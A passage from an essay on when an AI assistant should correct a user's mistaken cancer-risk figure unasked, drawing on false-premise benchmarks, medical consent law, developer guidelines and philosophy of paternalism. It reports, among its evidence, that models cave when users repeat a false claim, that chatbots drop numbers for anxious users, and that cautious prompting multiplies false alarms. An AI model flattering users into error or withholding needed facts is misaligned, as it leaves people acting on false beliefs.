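How much this matters depends on how often users are mistaken. Wang and colleagues read 100 real questions from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and found false premises in about 13%. At that rate, about 130 of every 1,000 users would ask a question with a false premise. A checker with Gemini's rates would flag about 125 of those users and about 600 of the other 870. It would therefore correct about 725 users, 17% of whom had made a mistake.

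That 17% is the positive predictive value of a correction. A developer who reads that the checker catches 96% of false premises and concludes that 96% of its corrections are warranted has made the same mistake as the woman. A system also neglects a base rate if it corrects people without considering how often they are wrong.

The figures in this illustration come from different sets of questions. The 13% describes general conversations, while the 96% and 69% describe single premises about cancer that people picked by hand, not whole replies. The cancer questions were also unusually hard. Zhu and colleagues assembled the sound ones from questions that language models had wrongly flagged as containing errors. On simpler factual questions, the same model with web search rejected 93.7% of false premises and 23.7% of true ones, which would make 37% of its corrections warranted.

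*RPCBench* (2026) found the opposite pattern in requests for recommendations. It gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests that differed only in whether a premise was faulty. The models criticised 24 of the 4,400 sound requests, or 0.55%, and caught 49.45% of the faulty ones. If 13% of users were mistaken, 93% of corrections would be warranted at these rates, but about half of the mistaken users would not be corrected.

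The table shows the same calculation for several sets of results. The last three columns give the share of corrections that would be warranted if 13%, 50% or 90% of users were mistaken.

| Test | False premises flagged | True premises flagged | 13% mistaken | 50% mistaken | 90% mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, cancer premises | 96% | 69% | 17% | 58% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro told to be cautious, cancer questions | 80% | 32% | 27% | 71% | 96% |
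| Gemini 3 Flash, simpler factual premises | 93.7% | 23.7% | 37% | 80% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with no special prompt, cancer questions | 41% | 4% | 60% | 91% | 99% |
| Eleven models, recommendation requests | 49.45% | 0.55% | 93% | 99% | Over 99% |

The two rows for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Zhu and colleagues, who used an automatic method to find a prompt that would make the model more careful about false presuppositions. With the new prompt, the model caught roughly twice as many errors, but it also raised eight times as many false alarms and scored lower on ordinary medical tests.

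The rows differ so much because their likelihood ratios differ. A flag from the first checker multiplies the odds that a user is mistaken by only 1.4 (96 ÷ 69), while a flag in the recommendation test multiplies them by about 90. A checker can do well on a benchmark made up entirely of false premises and still be nearly useless for deciding whom to correct, because such a benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has this limitation.

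The trade-off that Wang and colleagues found between catching errors and accepting truths is common but not inevitable. Better models may be able to catch more errors without rejecting more truths. In Sathyanathan and colleagues' test, switching on reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.6 points more accurate on false claims and 12.4 points more accurate on true ones. The smallest Qwen model improved on false claims but got worse on true ones.

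### How often users are mistaken

The 13% is a rough estimate from only 100 questions, so the true share in WildChat could plausibly be from about 8% to 21%. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies of natural questions that found 21% and 25%, and they expect false premises to be more common in medicine, where most users know little about the subject.

The Reddit data, by contrast, suggest that few users are mistaken. Of the 33,090 exchanges Sambara and colleagues started with, they kept 1,103, about 3%, in which a clinician had steered the patient away from a mistake. The true share may be higher, because they discarded some exchanges for other reasons and clinicians don't correct every error they see. If only 3% of users were mistaken, about 4% of the first checker's corrections would be warranted.

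An assistant replying to the woman must also choose a reference class. She could be counted among chatbot users, people asking about cancer, or people who have just given a test's sensitivity as their own risk after a positive result. The third group is the most informative, because people who draw that inference are much more likely to be mistaken than typical users. Nobody has measured how many people in this group are wrong. If 90% were, even the poor checker's corrections would be warranted 93% of the time.

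In that case, though, the checker would add very little, because an assistant that recognised this kind of message and corrected everyone who sent one would be right 90% of the time. The remaining users look mistaken but aren't, such as women from high-risk groups, and asking why they had the mammogram is a better way to identify them than using a general fact-checker.

A user's earlier messages may also help an assistant spot a mistaken premise. In *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and colleagues collected questions that people ask Google about common medications, and examined how the share of earlier questions containing errors relates to the chance that a later question contains one. If errors cluster within conversations, an assistant should be more ready to suspect an error from a user who has already made two. It should still check the new claim, since a person who was wrong about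 a drug's side effects may be right about her mammogram.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether models correct, unprompted, a base-rate error that a user states while asking about something else. The general results are the best guide available, but they could overstate or understate how likely a model is to correct the woman.

Models may catch her base-rate error more easily than a typical cancer myth. It is one of the best-known mistakes in the psychology of reasoning, and their training data includes many accounts of it, often with a mammogram as the example. Current models also solve the textbook version almost perfectly. Most of the failures described here involve older models, and the newest models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested gave in much less often than the others.

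However, no document states this woman's chance of cancer, whereas a fact-checker can look up whether advanced lymphoma is ever curable. Sambara and colleagues describe claims that depend on probability and on the patient's circumstances as an open problem for automatic fact-checking. A checker that rejects whatever it can't confirm would reject her 80% estimate, but it would also reject a correct estimate of 30% from a woman in her forties with a lump. Correcting her also means telling someone with a positive cancer test that her risk is lower than she thinks, and a model that has learned to be cautious with patients may avoid saying so.

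A researcher could settle much of this with matched pairs of messages. In both, a woman says that her mammogram was positive and that her chance of cancer is therefore 80%, then asks which treatment is best. In one, she had routine screening at forty with no symptoms. In the other, she belongs to a group in which cancer is so common that 80% is about right. The researcher would record whether each reply disputes the figure and whether it compares treatments even though she has no diagnosis. A model that disputes the 80% in both versions is reacting to a familiar mistake without checking whether she has made it. A model that disputes it in neither may still give the right figure when asked directly.

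## What patients want to be told and what the rules require

An assistant that recognises the woman's mistake and can explain it might still be wrong to mention it, because she might not want to hear it. The fifth premise of the argument for correction, that telling mistaken users respects them, depends partly on what those users want. Researchers have asked patients how they want to learn about risks and counted how many would rather not know. Courts, medical bodies and AI developers have written rules on what to tell people who haven't asked.

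### Numbers, words or both

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of words such as "rare" and "common". Eleven of them, with twelve separate samples, asked people whether they preferred risks in words or numbers. In ten samples, a majority (54% to 95%) chose numbers, alone or with words. Of the roughly 2,100 people across the samples, 64% wanted numbers in some form and 32% wanted words alone.

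Six of the samples could choose words, numbers or both:

| People asked | Words | Numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 307 family-practice patients | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| 294 maternity patients | 29% | 45% | 26% |
| 109 women at cancer clinics, without breast cancer | 22% | 50% | 18% |
| 84 women at cancer clinics, with breast cancer | 18% | 19% | 54% |
| 43 women seeking genetic counselling about cancer | 7% | 21% | 52% |
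| 210 cancer outpatients | 28% | 16% | 38% |

The two groups with cancer preferred a combination to either format alone. In *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, Carey, Herrmann and colleagues (2018) asked the outpatients in the last row how they wanted to hear their chances of long-term side effects, remission and five-year survival. Both formats together came first for all three, words alone came second, and only a small minority preferred not to hear their chances at all. When asked what a "very good" chance of remission meant, 27% of those who answered chose "more than 80%" and 24% chose "more than 90%", but three people chose "more than 30%".

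A narrow majority preferred words in two of the twelve samples, one of parents asked about the care of newborn babies (53%) and one of women at follow-up visits for breast cancer (52%). Neither group could choose both, so anyone who wanted a number with a few words to interpret it had to pick one, which may explain the preference for words. A survey about cancer prognosis fits this explanation. Andreadis and colleagues left it out of their count because people could tick more than one option. About 80% wanted a description in words and 53% wanted a figure, so at least a third must have wanted both, though nearly half did not ask for a figure.

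Doctors use numbers less often than these preferences suggest. Andreadis and colleagues cite one survey in which about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests, and another in which family doctors used numbers or graphs to describe heart risk in 27% of visits. Chatbots also often leave numbers out, especially when the user sounds anxious. Words are a poor substitute for numbers. Individual participants in the reviewed studies took "rare" to mean anything from 0% to 80%, and "common" anything from 10% to 100%. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), a review of ten randomised trials, found that the usual verbal terms led people to overestimate the risk of side effects.

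Most people in these surveys were imagining a situation and choosing a format for information they expected to get anyway. So their answers don't show that the woman with the mammogram wants a figure she didn't ask for. They do suggest that an assistant that mentions her risk should give her the 8% and a sentence on what it means. Some users will still dislike getting a number. Andreadis and colleagues note that people who are less skilled with numbers tend to be less comfortable receiving them.

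### People who would rather not know

James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome sequenced on the condition that he did not learn about one gene associated with Alzheimer's disease. Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025) open *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* with his case. They combined 92 studies and six national survey datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries, and estimated that 30% of people avoid medical information or are likely to.

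| Disease | Share avoiding information | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13% to 36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23% to 35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25% to 39% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2% to 81% |

The rates are highest for Huntington's and Alzheimer's, which are incurable and have few treatments. This is what you would expect if people avoid information they can't act on. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the order of the rows makes it look, because the intervals overlap and the Alzheimer's figure comes from three small studies. The cancer figure is much more reliable because it comes from 25 studies.

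The 29% in Offer and colleagues' analysis are people who avoided information or said they probably would, stayed away from doctors, refused tests or failed to return for their results. None of these categories covers someone who has had the test, knows the result and has misunderstood it, so the figure doesn't show that 29% of women with a positive mammogram don't want an explanation of it. Their reasons may well differ too. Perceived stigma was the strongest predictor of avoidance in the analysis, and a person might refuse an HIV test for fear of what the neighbours would think. That fear has less to do with whether someone who already has a result and is asking a chatbot about it wants to understand it.

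A patient may still want to avoid an explanation. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* distinguishes behavioural avoidance, such as leaving a letter unopened, from cognitive avoidance, which is not attending to available information. It also describes passive avoidance, which is not asking a question for fear of the answer. Clinicians find this form hard to identify because they would need to know why the person kept quiet. The woman who asks only about her appointment could be avoiding the subject of cancer. But she brought up the 80% herself, which suggests she is willing to think about her chances. The simplest explanation for her not asking about the figure is that she thinks she knows it.

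An assistant couldn't use what it knows about people to tell which of them avoid information. Even perceived stigma, which correlated with avoidance at 0.36 in three studies, would account for only about 13% of the variation between people. Feeling overloaded with information had a correlation of 0.26, and anxiety only 0.14. Gender, race and how threatening people found the disease made no detectable difference. The overload result is the most useful here, because an assistant can control how much it writes. A short correction is less likely to drive people away than a page of statistics, though Offer and colleagues' correlations don't prove that overload causes avoidance.

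The reviewers had also planned to analyse how avoidance affects people's wellbeing and survival, but found too little data. Most of the reports they covered still included a judgement about avoidance, usually that it is bad.

For the woman at routine screening, the correction is good news because it lowers her estimate from 80% to 8%. The woman who has a lump and thinks her chance is 1% would learn that it is closer to 30%. She seems more likely to avoid the information, but she needs it more because she is planning to put off the biopsy.

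An assistant could let both of them choose by saying that their figure doesn't describe their own risk and offering to explain what the result means. Only the new number would be optional, because a user who accepts the first statement already knows she was wrong. She would then have to decide whether to ask for the number without knowing if her risk is higher or lower than she thought, and some women would probably imagine the worst. Giving the lower figure straight away seems kinder to someone who has just written "80%".

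### Correction by a chatbot or a clinician

No published experiment seems to have compared how patients react when a chatbot and a clinician correct the same misreading of a test result. Some people may find it less embarrassing to be wrong in front of software. Others may dismiss a correction from something that has never examined them, particularly if they believe the 80% came from their doctor. Offer and colleagues found that people who trusted the medical system more tended to avoid information less (a correlation of −0.25), but that is weak evidence about trust in a chatbot.

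A researcher could test this by using the same set of replies for all participants but telling half that a doctor wrote them and half that a chatbot did. In each half, some replies would correct the 80%, some would give the 8% without comment and some would describe only the appointment. Participants would then say how likely they think cancer is, how worried they are, how far they trust the source and what they plan to do next. The study should include people for whom the correct figure is higher than they thought, because relief at a lower number could otherwise be mistaken for gratitude for the correction.

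### What clinicians owe their patients

The law in Britain changed in 2015 with *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Among mothers with diabetes, the baby's shoulders get stuck in 9% to 10% of vaginal births. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk, because the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small and she thought most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

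The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if "a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance" to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Before that ruling, British courts had mostly asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have withheld the information.

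Two parts of the judgment bear on unrequested correction. Montgomery had said she was worried about the baby's size but hadn't asked about specific risks. The court held that this didn't excuse the doctor, since patients often don't know there is anything to ask about. The woman with the mammogram is in that position. The court also held that a percentage can't settle whether a risk is material. It followed an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), about a woman who was nearly blind in one eye and lost the sight of the other after an operation. The risk was about 1 in 14,000, but it was plainly significant for someone with one good eye.

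The duty has three exceptions. A patient may decide that she doesn't want to hear about the risks. A doctor may give urgent treatment to someone who can't consent, for example because she is unconscious. And a doctor may withhold information if telling the patient would seriously damage her health, though the court warned doctors not to abuse this exception. Nothing suggests that the third exception applies to a woman whose risk is a tenth of what she fears.

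*Montgomery* concerns the risks of treatment, so it doesn't directly require a doctor to correct someone's reading of a test. It becomes relevant if the follow-up leads to a biopsy, because a woman who wrongly thinks she probably has cancer would be relying on that belief when she weighs the procedure. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, goes further in its 2020 guidance on consent. It tells doctors to give patients the information they want or need to make a decision, which usually includes the diagnosis and how uncertain it is. Doctors may withhold information to prevent serious harm, but the Council doesn't count upsetting the patient as serious harm.

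The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England, explains how to present risk in its 2021 guideline on shared decision making. It advises staff to prefer absolute risks to relative ones, "10 in 100" to "10%", and numbers to words like "rare". It also recommends keeping the same denominator when comparing risks, and saying both how many people have an outcome and how many don't. For the woman, that means saying that 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer and the other 95 don't. NICE calls "10 in 100" a natural frequency, but by Gigerenzer's definition it is one only when the other counts are given too. Staff who followed the wording literally could tell her "8 in 100" without explaining her 80%.

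NICE also asks staff to give information in small amounts and check that the patient has understood, for instance by having her explain it back. A chatbot can easily keep the amounts small, but checking understanding is more awkward when someone has asked a quick question about an appointment.

### Why these duties do not bind a general chatbot

A doctor owes these duties because she has taken on a patient. She recommends a treatment, asks for consent and can lose her licence. A general chatbot is unlicensed and doesn't obtain consent to treatment. NICE wrote its guideline for health and care staff, and it is not legally binding even on them. The company behind a chatbot may face claims under consumer-protection, product-liability or medical-device law, but those laws differ between countries and don't simply transfer a doctor's duty to software. The doctor's duty also varies, and many American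 states still judge her disclosure by what other doctors would have said.

There are also practical reasons not to apply the rules to chatbots. The *Montgomery* test depends on what the doctor knows or should know about the patient, and a chatbot often has only the information in one message. The court wanted a conversation in which the doctor learns what matters to the patient. A reply that listed every material risk to a stranger would satisfy the wording of the test but not its purpose, and the judges said that doctors don't fulfil the duty by bombarding patients with technical information.

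The court's reasoning applies to chatbots more easily than the rule itself does. The court required doctors to volunteer information because patients can't ask about what they don't know, and neither can someone using a chatbot.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 revision has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The woman's message is such a situation, since she gave no instruction about the 80%.

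Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values. Honesty covers what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, so the clinical rules can apply indirectly. If explaining a test result in plain numbers is a professional norm, a model that follows the Spec has some reason to do it, although no court would hold the model to the standard in *Montgomery*.

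*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage closest to the woman's case, which deals with the gap between what users ask for and what they would want on reflection. OpenAI rejects a model that follows instructions only literally. It also rejects one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". Instead, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. When appropriate, it "can surface these considerations and help the user reflect", but it should then leave the decision to the user.

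This supports mentioning the 8%, but the wording permits the correction more than it requires it, and "when appropriate" leaves the disputed point open. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email, and who can reread it and cool down. Reflection wouldn't get the woman from 80% to 8%, because she doesn't have the base rate. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

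Earlier versions used similar language for different purposes. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) cited a wish to "avoid being paternalistic" when explaining why users could override most of its rules. There, paternalism meant restricting what people can make the model do, not telling them facts. The same document lists giving users "the information they need to make their own informed decisions" as one way to limit the damage from a model's errors. It also commits OpenAI's own consumer products to "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", under a heading that Mowshowitz reports is unchanged in the new version. Advice to keep the follow-up appointment would surely count as safety-critical, but it is less clear whether the 8% figure would.

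OpenAI also tells its models not to say what they think people want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). This makes little difference for the woman at routine screening, because the truth is also what she would like to hear. It matters for the woman with a lump, who would be pleased to hear the same 8% but shouldn't be given that figure. Constantin adds that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

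### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. The constitution is still fairly specific about volunteering information. Anthropic wants Claude to share relevant information by default, but other considerations can outweigh this, such as the information not being useful enough to include.

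Anthropic sets a much stricter standard for deception. Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind, and should not deliberately use true statements to create a false impression. Anthropic says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude can choose what to emphasise and put things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead.

Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make, and to care about their long-term wellbeing. It lists needless caveats and unrequested lectures among the faults of an overcautious assistant, and explaining Bayes' rule to someone who didn't ask could easily be both.

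### Where the developers' rules pull apart

The rules mostly support a brief correction when the woman asks her original question, about what happens at the appointment. Anthropic's default supports sharing the 8%, since correcting a tenfold error about cancer is clearly relevant and useful. OpenAI's value of human agency also supports it, if agency includes understanding your own test result. Faithfulness to her intent would count against a correction only if you read her intent as narrowly as her question, which OpenAI warns against. But an assistant that described the appointment without correcting her would not break either developer's rules on lying, because it would have said nothing false.

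Suppose a patient asks which treatment is best given her 80% chance, and that figure is wrong. Claude could compare the treatments accurately without correcting her. It is debatable whether that would break Anthropic's ban on misleading people, since Claude didn't create the false impression. The default in favour of sharing relevant information is a simpler reason to correct her.

The values conflict more sharply if she writes, "Please don't give me any odds, just tell me about the appointment." Respect for her choices then favours leaving the number out, and *Montgomery* would let a doctor do the same. But if she adds that she is resigning tomorrow because she has an 80% chance of cancer, saying nothing about the number would leave her to quit her job over a mistaken belief. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's approach as warning people who are making a mistake and then letting them make it. An assistant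 could do that here without giving her any odds, by telling her that the 80% isn't her own chance of cancer and that she may want to wait for the follow-up before resigning.

A business can also restrict the conversation. A clinic might build an appointment chatbot on OpenAI's model and instruct it not to discuss results, perhaps with good reason, since the chatbot can't see why a patient had the scan. OpenAI ranks such an instruction above the user's requests and its own default guidance, but below its firmest rules. Anthropic also accepts that a business can have legitimate reasons for its model not to volunteer information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this kind of deference on the grounds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. A doctor at the same clinic couldn't rely on that defence, because she would still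 have a duty to the patient even if her employer told her to talk only about appointments. The chatbot could still tell the patient that it can't discuss results and that she should ask the clinic what the 80% means before acting on it.

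## When an unrequested correction is respectful and when it is paternalistic

A user may resent a correction even if the developer's rules permit it. If the woman with the mammogram reads that her chance of cancer is 8% and feels talked down to, learning that OpenAI's Model Spec allows the reply won't help her. Her complaint would be that the assistant was paternalistic and treated her like a child. Whether a true statement can be paternalistic depends on what counts as paternalism.

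### Interference, consent and motive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, by action or omission, without her consent and only because you believe it will be good for her. Standard examples include seat-belt laws and doctors hiding a diagnosis from a patient.

An unrequested correction easily meets the condition about consent, which requires only that the woman never agreed to it. It usually meets the condition about motive too, since she is the main person who gains from knowing the 8%. It is much harder to see what the correction interferes with. Cholbi (2016) uses "liberty view" for the idea that paternalism targets a person's capacity to act as she desires, and a true sentence about mammograms doesn't interfere with that capacity. If autonomy means running your life by your own judgment, the sentence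 probably adds to it, because she can't weigh her options well with a figure ten times too high.

Philosophers who dislike paternalism often recommend informing people instead. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge. A *soft paternalist*, who would interfere only to find out whether someone knows what he is doing, would hold the man back if nobody could explain the danger in a language he understood. Joel Feinberg thought it permissible to step in with information when someone isn't choosing fully voluntarily, provided you then respect the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists withholding information among the clear cases of interference, if the person has a right to it.

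### Epistemic paternalism

Some philosophers call interference that aims to improve a person's beliefs *epistemic paternalism*. Elizabeth Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, traces the discussion to Alvin Goldman, who wrote in 1991 about judges keeping evidence from a jury that might weigh it badly. His definition covers only withholding evidence. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij later widened it to any interference with someone's inquiry, without consulting her, for the good of her beliefs. Jackson's definition requires a lack of consent rather than a lack of consultation, because you could consult someone and then interfere even though she said no. She also suggests that the interference must be intentional and significant.

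Under the wider definitions, telling someone a fact can be paternalistic. Jackson's examples are spoiling a film and telling a patient about a condition she has chosen not to know about. But Jackson places unrequested facts among the more innocent cases, along with a neighbour who insists on describing his day, and doubts that such cases are paternalistic at all.

| Definition | Volunteering the 8% | Keeping it back to spare her feelings |
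|---|---|---|
| Standard paternalism | Doubtful, since she keeps every option | Yes, if she has a right to the figure |
| Epistemic, Goldman | No, since it adds evidence | No, since her belief stays wrong |
| Epistemic, Ahlstrom-Vij | Yes, if an extra fact interferes with her inquiry | No, since her belief stays wrong |
| Epistemic, Jackson | Only if the interference is significant | No, since her belief stays wrong |

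An assistant can meet Goldman's definition of epistemic paternalism in a way that few people would mind. For example, it might not tell a woman that a positive mammogram makes cancer almost eight times as likely, because she might remember only that number and overestimate her risk. It would be withholding evidence to give her a more accurate belief, as textbook writers often do. Showing that a reply is epistemically paternalistic is therefore not enough to show that anything is wrong with it.

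Ahlstrom-Vij's test of when such interference is justified includes an *alignment condition*, which requires that reasons concerning a person's beliefs and reasons concerning the rest of her life favor the same choice. For the woman at routine screening, both favor correction, because the true figure is also less frightening. They could conflict if hearing "8%" led her to skip her follow-up.

### Tsai's argument

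In "Rational Persuasion as Paternalism" (2014), George Tsai made the best-known case that giving someone reasons and evidence can be paternalistic. He used *rational persuasion* to mean offering reasons, evidence or arguments in a way that helps someone decide rationally. Most philosophers had contrasted this with paternalism.

His main example, which Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, discusses at length, is a father and daughter. Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy, and a month to choose. Her father, Peter, thinks she will choose badly. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials, makes it plain that he wants her to choose law, and isn't open to changing his own mind. Everything he shows her may be accurate. Tsai thinks he has still wronged her, and his argument has three premises:

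1. Peter acts out of distrust. He doubts that Claire can gather and weigh the evidence well enough to look after her own interests.
2. He conveys this to her. By producing the evidence a month early, he implies that she wouldn't have found it herself.
3. He intrudes on her deliberation. She loses the chance to work through the question on her own, so the decision is less fully hers.

Tsai treats these conditions as jointly sufficient, so a case that fails one of them might still be paternalistic for some other reason.

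The premise about distrust is hard to apply to a language model, because it isn't clear that a model has motives. But its developers do, and if they instruct it to check every probability a user mentions, they are acting on a view of how well users reason. The premise about the message applies more directly, because a reply that opens with "You have misunderstood your result" conveys a low opinion of the reader whether or not anyone holds that opinion.

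The premise about intrusion doesn't fit the woman well. Claire is in the middle of a decision and has the means to research it, whereas the woman regards her 80% as settled, so correcting it wouldn't interrupt any deliberation. She has yet to make the decisions that are properly hers, such as whether to tell her employer. An assistant that told her what to do about those would be much more like Peter.

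### Objections to Tsai

Galley accepts that Peter behaves badly but blames features of the case that aren't essential to persuasion. Each of Tsai's conditions comes in degrees. Everyone lacks time and information, so Peter could have assumed that Claire had missed one useful statistic without assuming that she would get the whole decision wrong. He could have acknowledged that the choice was hers before presenting the evidence. Above all, he could have listened. Galley borrows Colin Marshall's idea that respecting people as reasoners means offering them reasons, pointing out their errors and being open to learning from them.

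That last requirement is useful because an assistant can easily meet it. Asking the woman whether she had noticed a lump gives her a chance to show that the 8% is wrong for her. She may know something that overturns the correction, and an assistant that never asks treats her only as someone to inform. Several models give way when she merely repeats the 80%, but being open to her reasons doesn't require that.

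In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) raises the related objection that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. If Bondy is right, Tsai has shown only that people can present good evidence badly, which is a weaker conclusion than the one in his title. But the weaker conclusion is the one developers need to worry about, because assistants can also present good evidence badly.

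Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, objects that Tsai's conditions don't suit medicine, because a doctor who thinks she knows more about drugs than her patient is normally right, and patients often need help to reason about treatment. Fleisje proposes a different distinction, using recordings from a Norwegian hospital. In one, a patient with bowel cancer is choosing between two equally effective drugs. An earlier doctor had told her that one of them causes numbness that can incapacitate people. Her new doctor explains how to avoid severe numbness and why the other drug is riskier for her, and the patient changes her mind. Fleisje calls this *convincing*, which includes correcting misguided beliefs, and doesn't consider it paternalistic.

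In another recording, a man about to have a kidney stone operation dreads the needle for a spinal block and asks for a general anaesthetic. The doctor answers his worries one by one, but he still prefers the general anaesthetic. She keeps arguing until he hesitantly agrees to the spinal block. Fleisje calls this *persuading*, in a narrower sense than Tsai's, and does consider it paternalistic, because the doctor overrides what the patient wants.

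This distinction suits an assistant better than Tsai's. The assistant can tell the woman why 80% isn't her chance of cancer and let her decide what to do. If she understands the 8% figure and still wants to tell her employer today, the assistant should stop there, because repeating the statistics would pressure her to change a preference she is entitled to have. Fleisje admits that the line is blurry in practice. The patient who changed drugs also said that the doctor had the competence, so she may have been trusting the doctor as much as following the argument.

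Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be objectionable but disagrees about why. Harter thinks it is objectionable when it goes against the person's will. On this view the user's wishes are central, so the same explanation could be welcome to one woman and an imposition on another who had asked not to hear it.

Mitchell and Douglas (2024) think Tsai didn't go far enough. In *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, they argue that a persuader may lack the standing to persuade, perhaps because she barely knows the other person or has arrived after the decision. They imagine an acquaintance who hears that a woman is unexpectedly pregnant and offers excellent but unrequested reasons for continuing or ending the pregnancy. An assistant that argued for or against a mastectomy would be in the acquaintance's position. But their example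 concerns what someone should do with her life, and explaining what a number on a leaflet means hardly requires a close friendship.

### Nudges, boosts and the source of the mistake

How insulting a correction is depends partly on what it implies about the cause of the error. Gigerenzer (2015) argues in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* that researchers and governments have been too quick to blame people's minds. He is criticizing the case for *nudges*, which are changes to how a choice is presented that make people more likely to pick one option without removing the others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended nudging partly by arguing that people make systematic errors, including failing to follow Bayes' rule. Gigerenzer replies that these errors are due in large part to poor presentation and poor schooling, and that even children can learn to reason about risk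 from suitable numbers or pictures.

Mammography is one of his examples. Many countries send women over fifty a letter with an appointment already booked, and leaflets often state that screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by 20%. This is a drop from about 5 deaths per 1,000 women to about 4 over ten years. The booked appointment and the 20% figure raise attendance without helping women understand the screening.

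Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, distinguish nudges from *boosts*, which aim to make people better at deciding for themselves. An assistant could use either on the woman with the mammogram. "Only 8%" and "eight times what it was" are both true, but they would nudge her in opposite directions. Putting "please go" before the figures is also a nudge, though a mild one that most people would accept. Explaining the 8% with 1,000 imagined women is closer to a boost, because it might teach her to ask "80% of whom?" before she panics next time, though one explanation in a chat may well not be enough.

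Sunstein uses "nudge" so broadly that it covers warnings, reminders and disclosures, which would make every correction a nudge. Gigerenzer objects that this makes the word meaningless, and he has a point. But even under the broad definition, you can still ask whether someone chose the wording to get the woman to an appointment or to help her understand her result.

The pooled results on natural frequencies allow a rough test of Gigerenzer's diagnosis. Changing from percentages to counts cuts the share of people who fail from about 96% to 76%, a reduction of roughly a fifth, and adding a picture brings the reduction to a little under half. If his claim is that percentages alone explain the error, it is wrong. His broader claim about education holds up better, because most people can solve such problems right after a good lesson. Nobody has tested adults who learned to reason in counts from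 childhood, so it is unclear how much difficulty they would still have.

An assistant therefore shouldn't tell the woman that a better leaflet would have corrected her misreading, because it probably wouldn't have. It can truthfully tell her that most people read the 80% as she did, including most of the doctors in one well-known survey. This bears on Tsai's premise about the message, because when nearly everyone makes a mistake, pointing it out implies almost nothing about the ability of the person who made it. She may not know how common the mistake is, so it is worth mentioning briefly.

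### Disrespect in saying nothing

Keeping quiet can also express a low opinion of someone. Galley describes David, a professor who stops at a diner on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation. A pregnant waitress, Rebecca, tells him that she will refuse all vaccines for her child. David has the evidence ready for his lecture that evening, but he says nothing because he decides that Rebecca couldn't weigh it. Galley thinks this is paternalistic because David substitutes his judgement of her abilities for her own. He takes what P. F. Strawson called an "objective attitude" to her, managing her instead of reasoning with her. Galley's remedy is to assume that she has made an error that evidence could fix, not that she is incapable of following evidence.

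An assistant that didn't correct the 80% on the grounds that frightened people can't handle numbers would resemble David. Chatbots leave out numbers more often when a question sounds anxious. Developers may not have intended this. If they didn't, the omission doesn't meet Jackson's requirement that epistemic paternalism be intentional, but the anxious user still doesn't get the figure.

Galley accepts that silence is often innocent. David might stay silent because Rebecca has six tables to serve. Simon, another of Galley's characters, believes that governments should act on climate change but knows too little to argue the point, so he does nothing wrong by staying silent. An assistant that can't tell which base rate applies is in Simon's position, and its silence would reflect doubt about its own knowledge rather than about the user's mind.

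Judging silence only by its motive overlooks the harm it can do. Rebecca's child goes unvaccinated whether David kept quiet out of contempt or tiredness. Galley is also writing about moral disagreement, which may persist even when people understand each other perfectly. The woman's mistake is factual, so the case against silence is simpler. If she quits her job because of the 80%, an assistant that could see the error and didn't mention it has let her down, even if its designers thought highly of her intelligence.

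### Four conditions

These arguments suggest that an assistant should correct a user unasked when four conditions hold:

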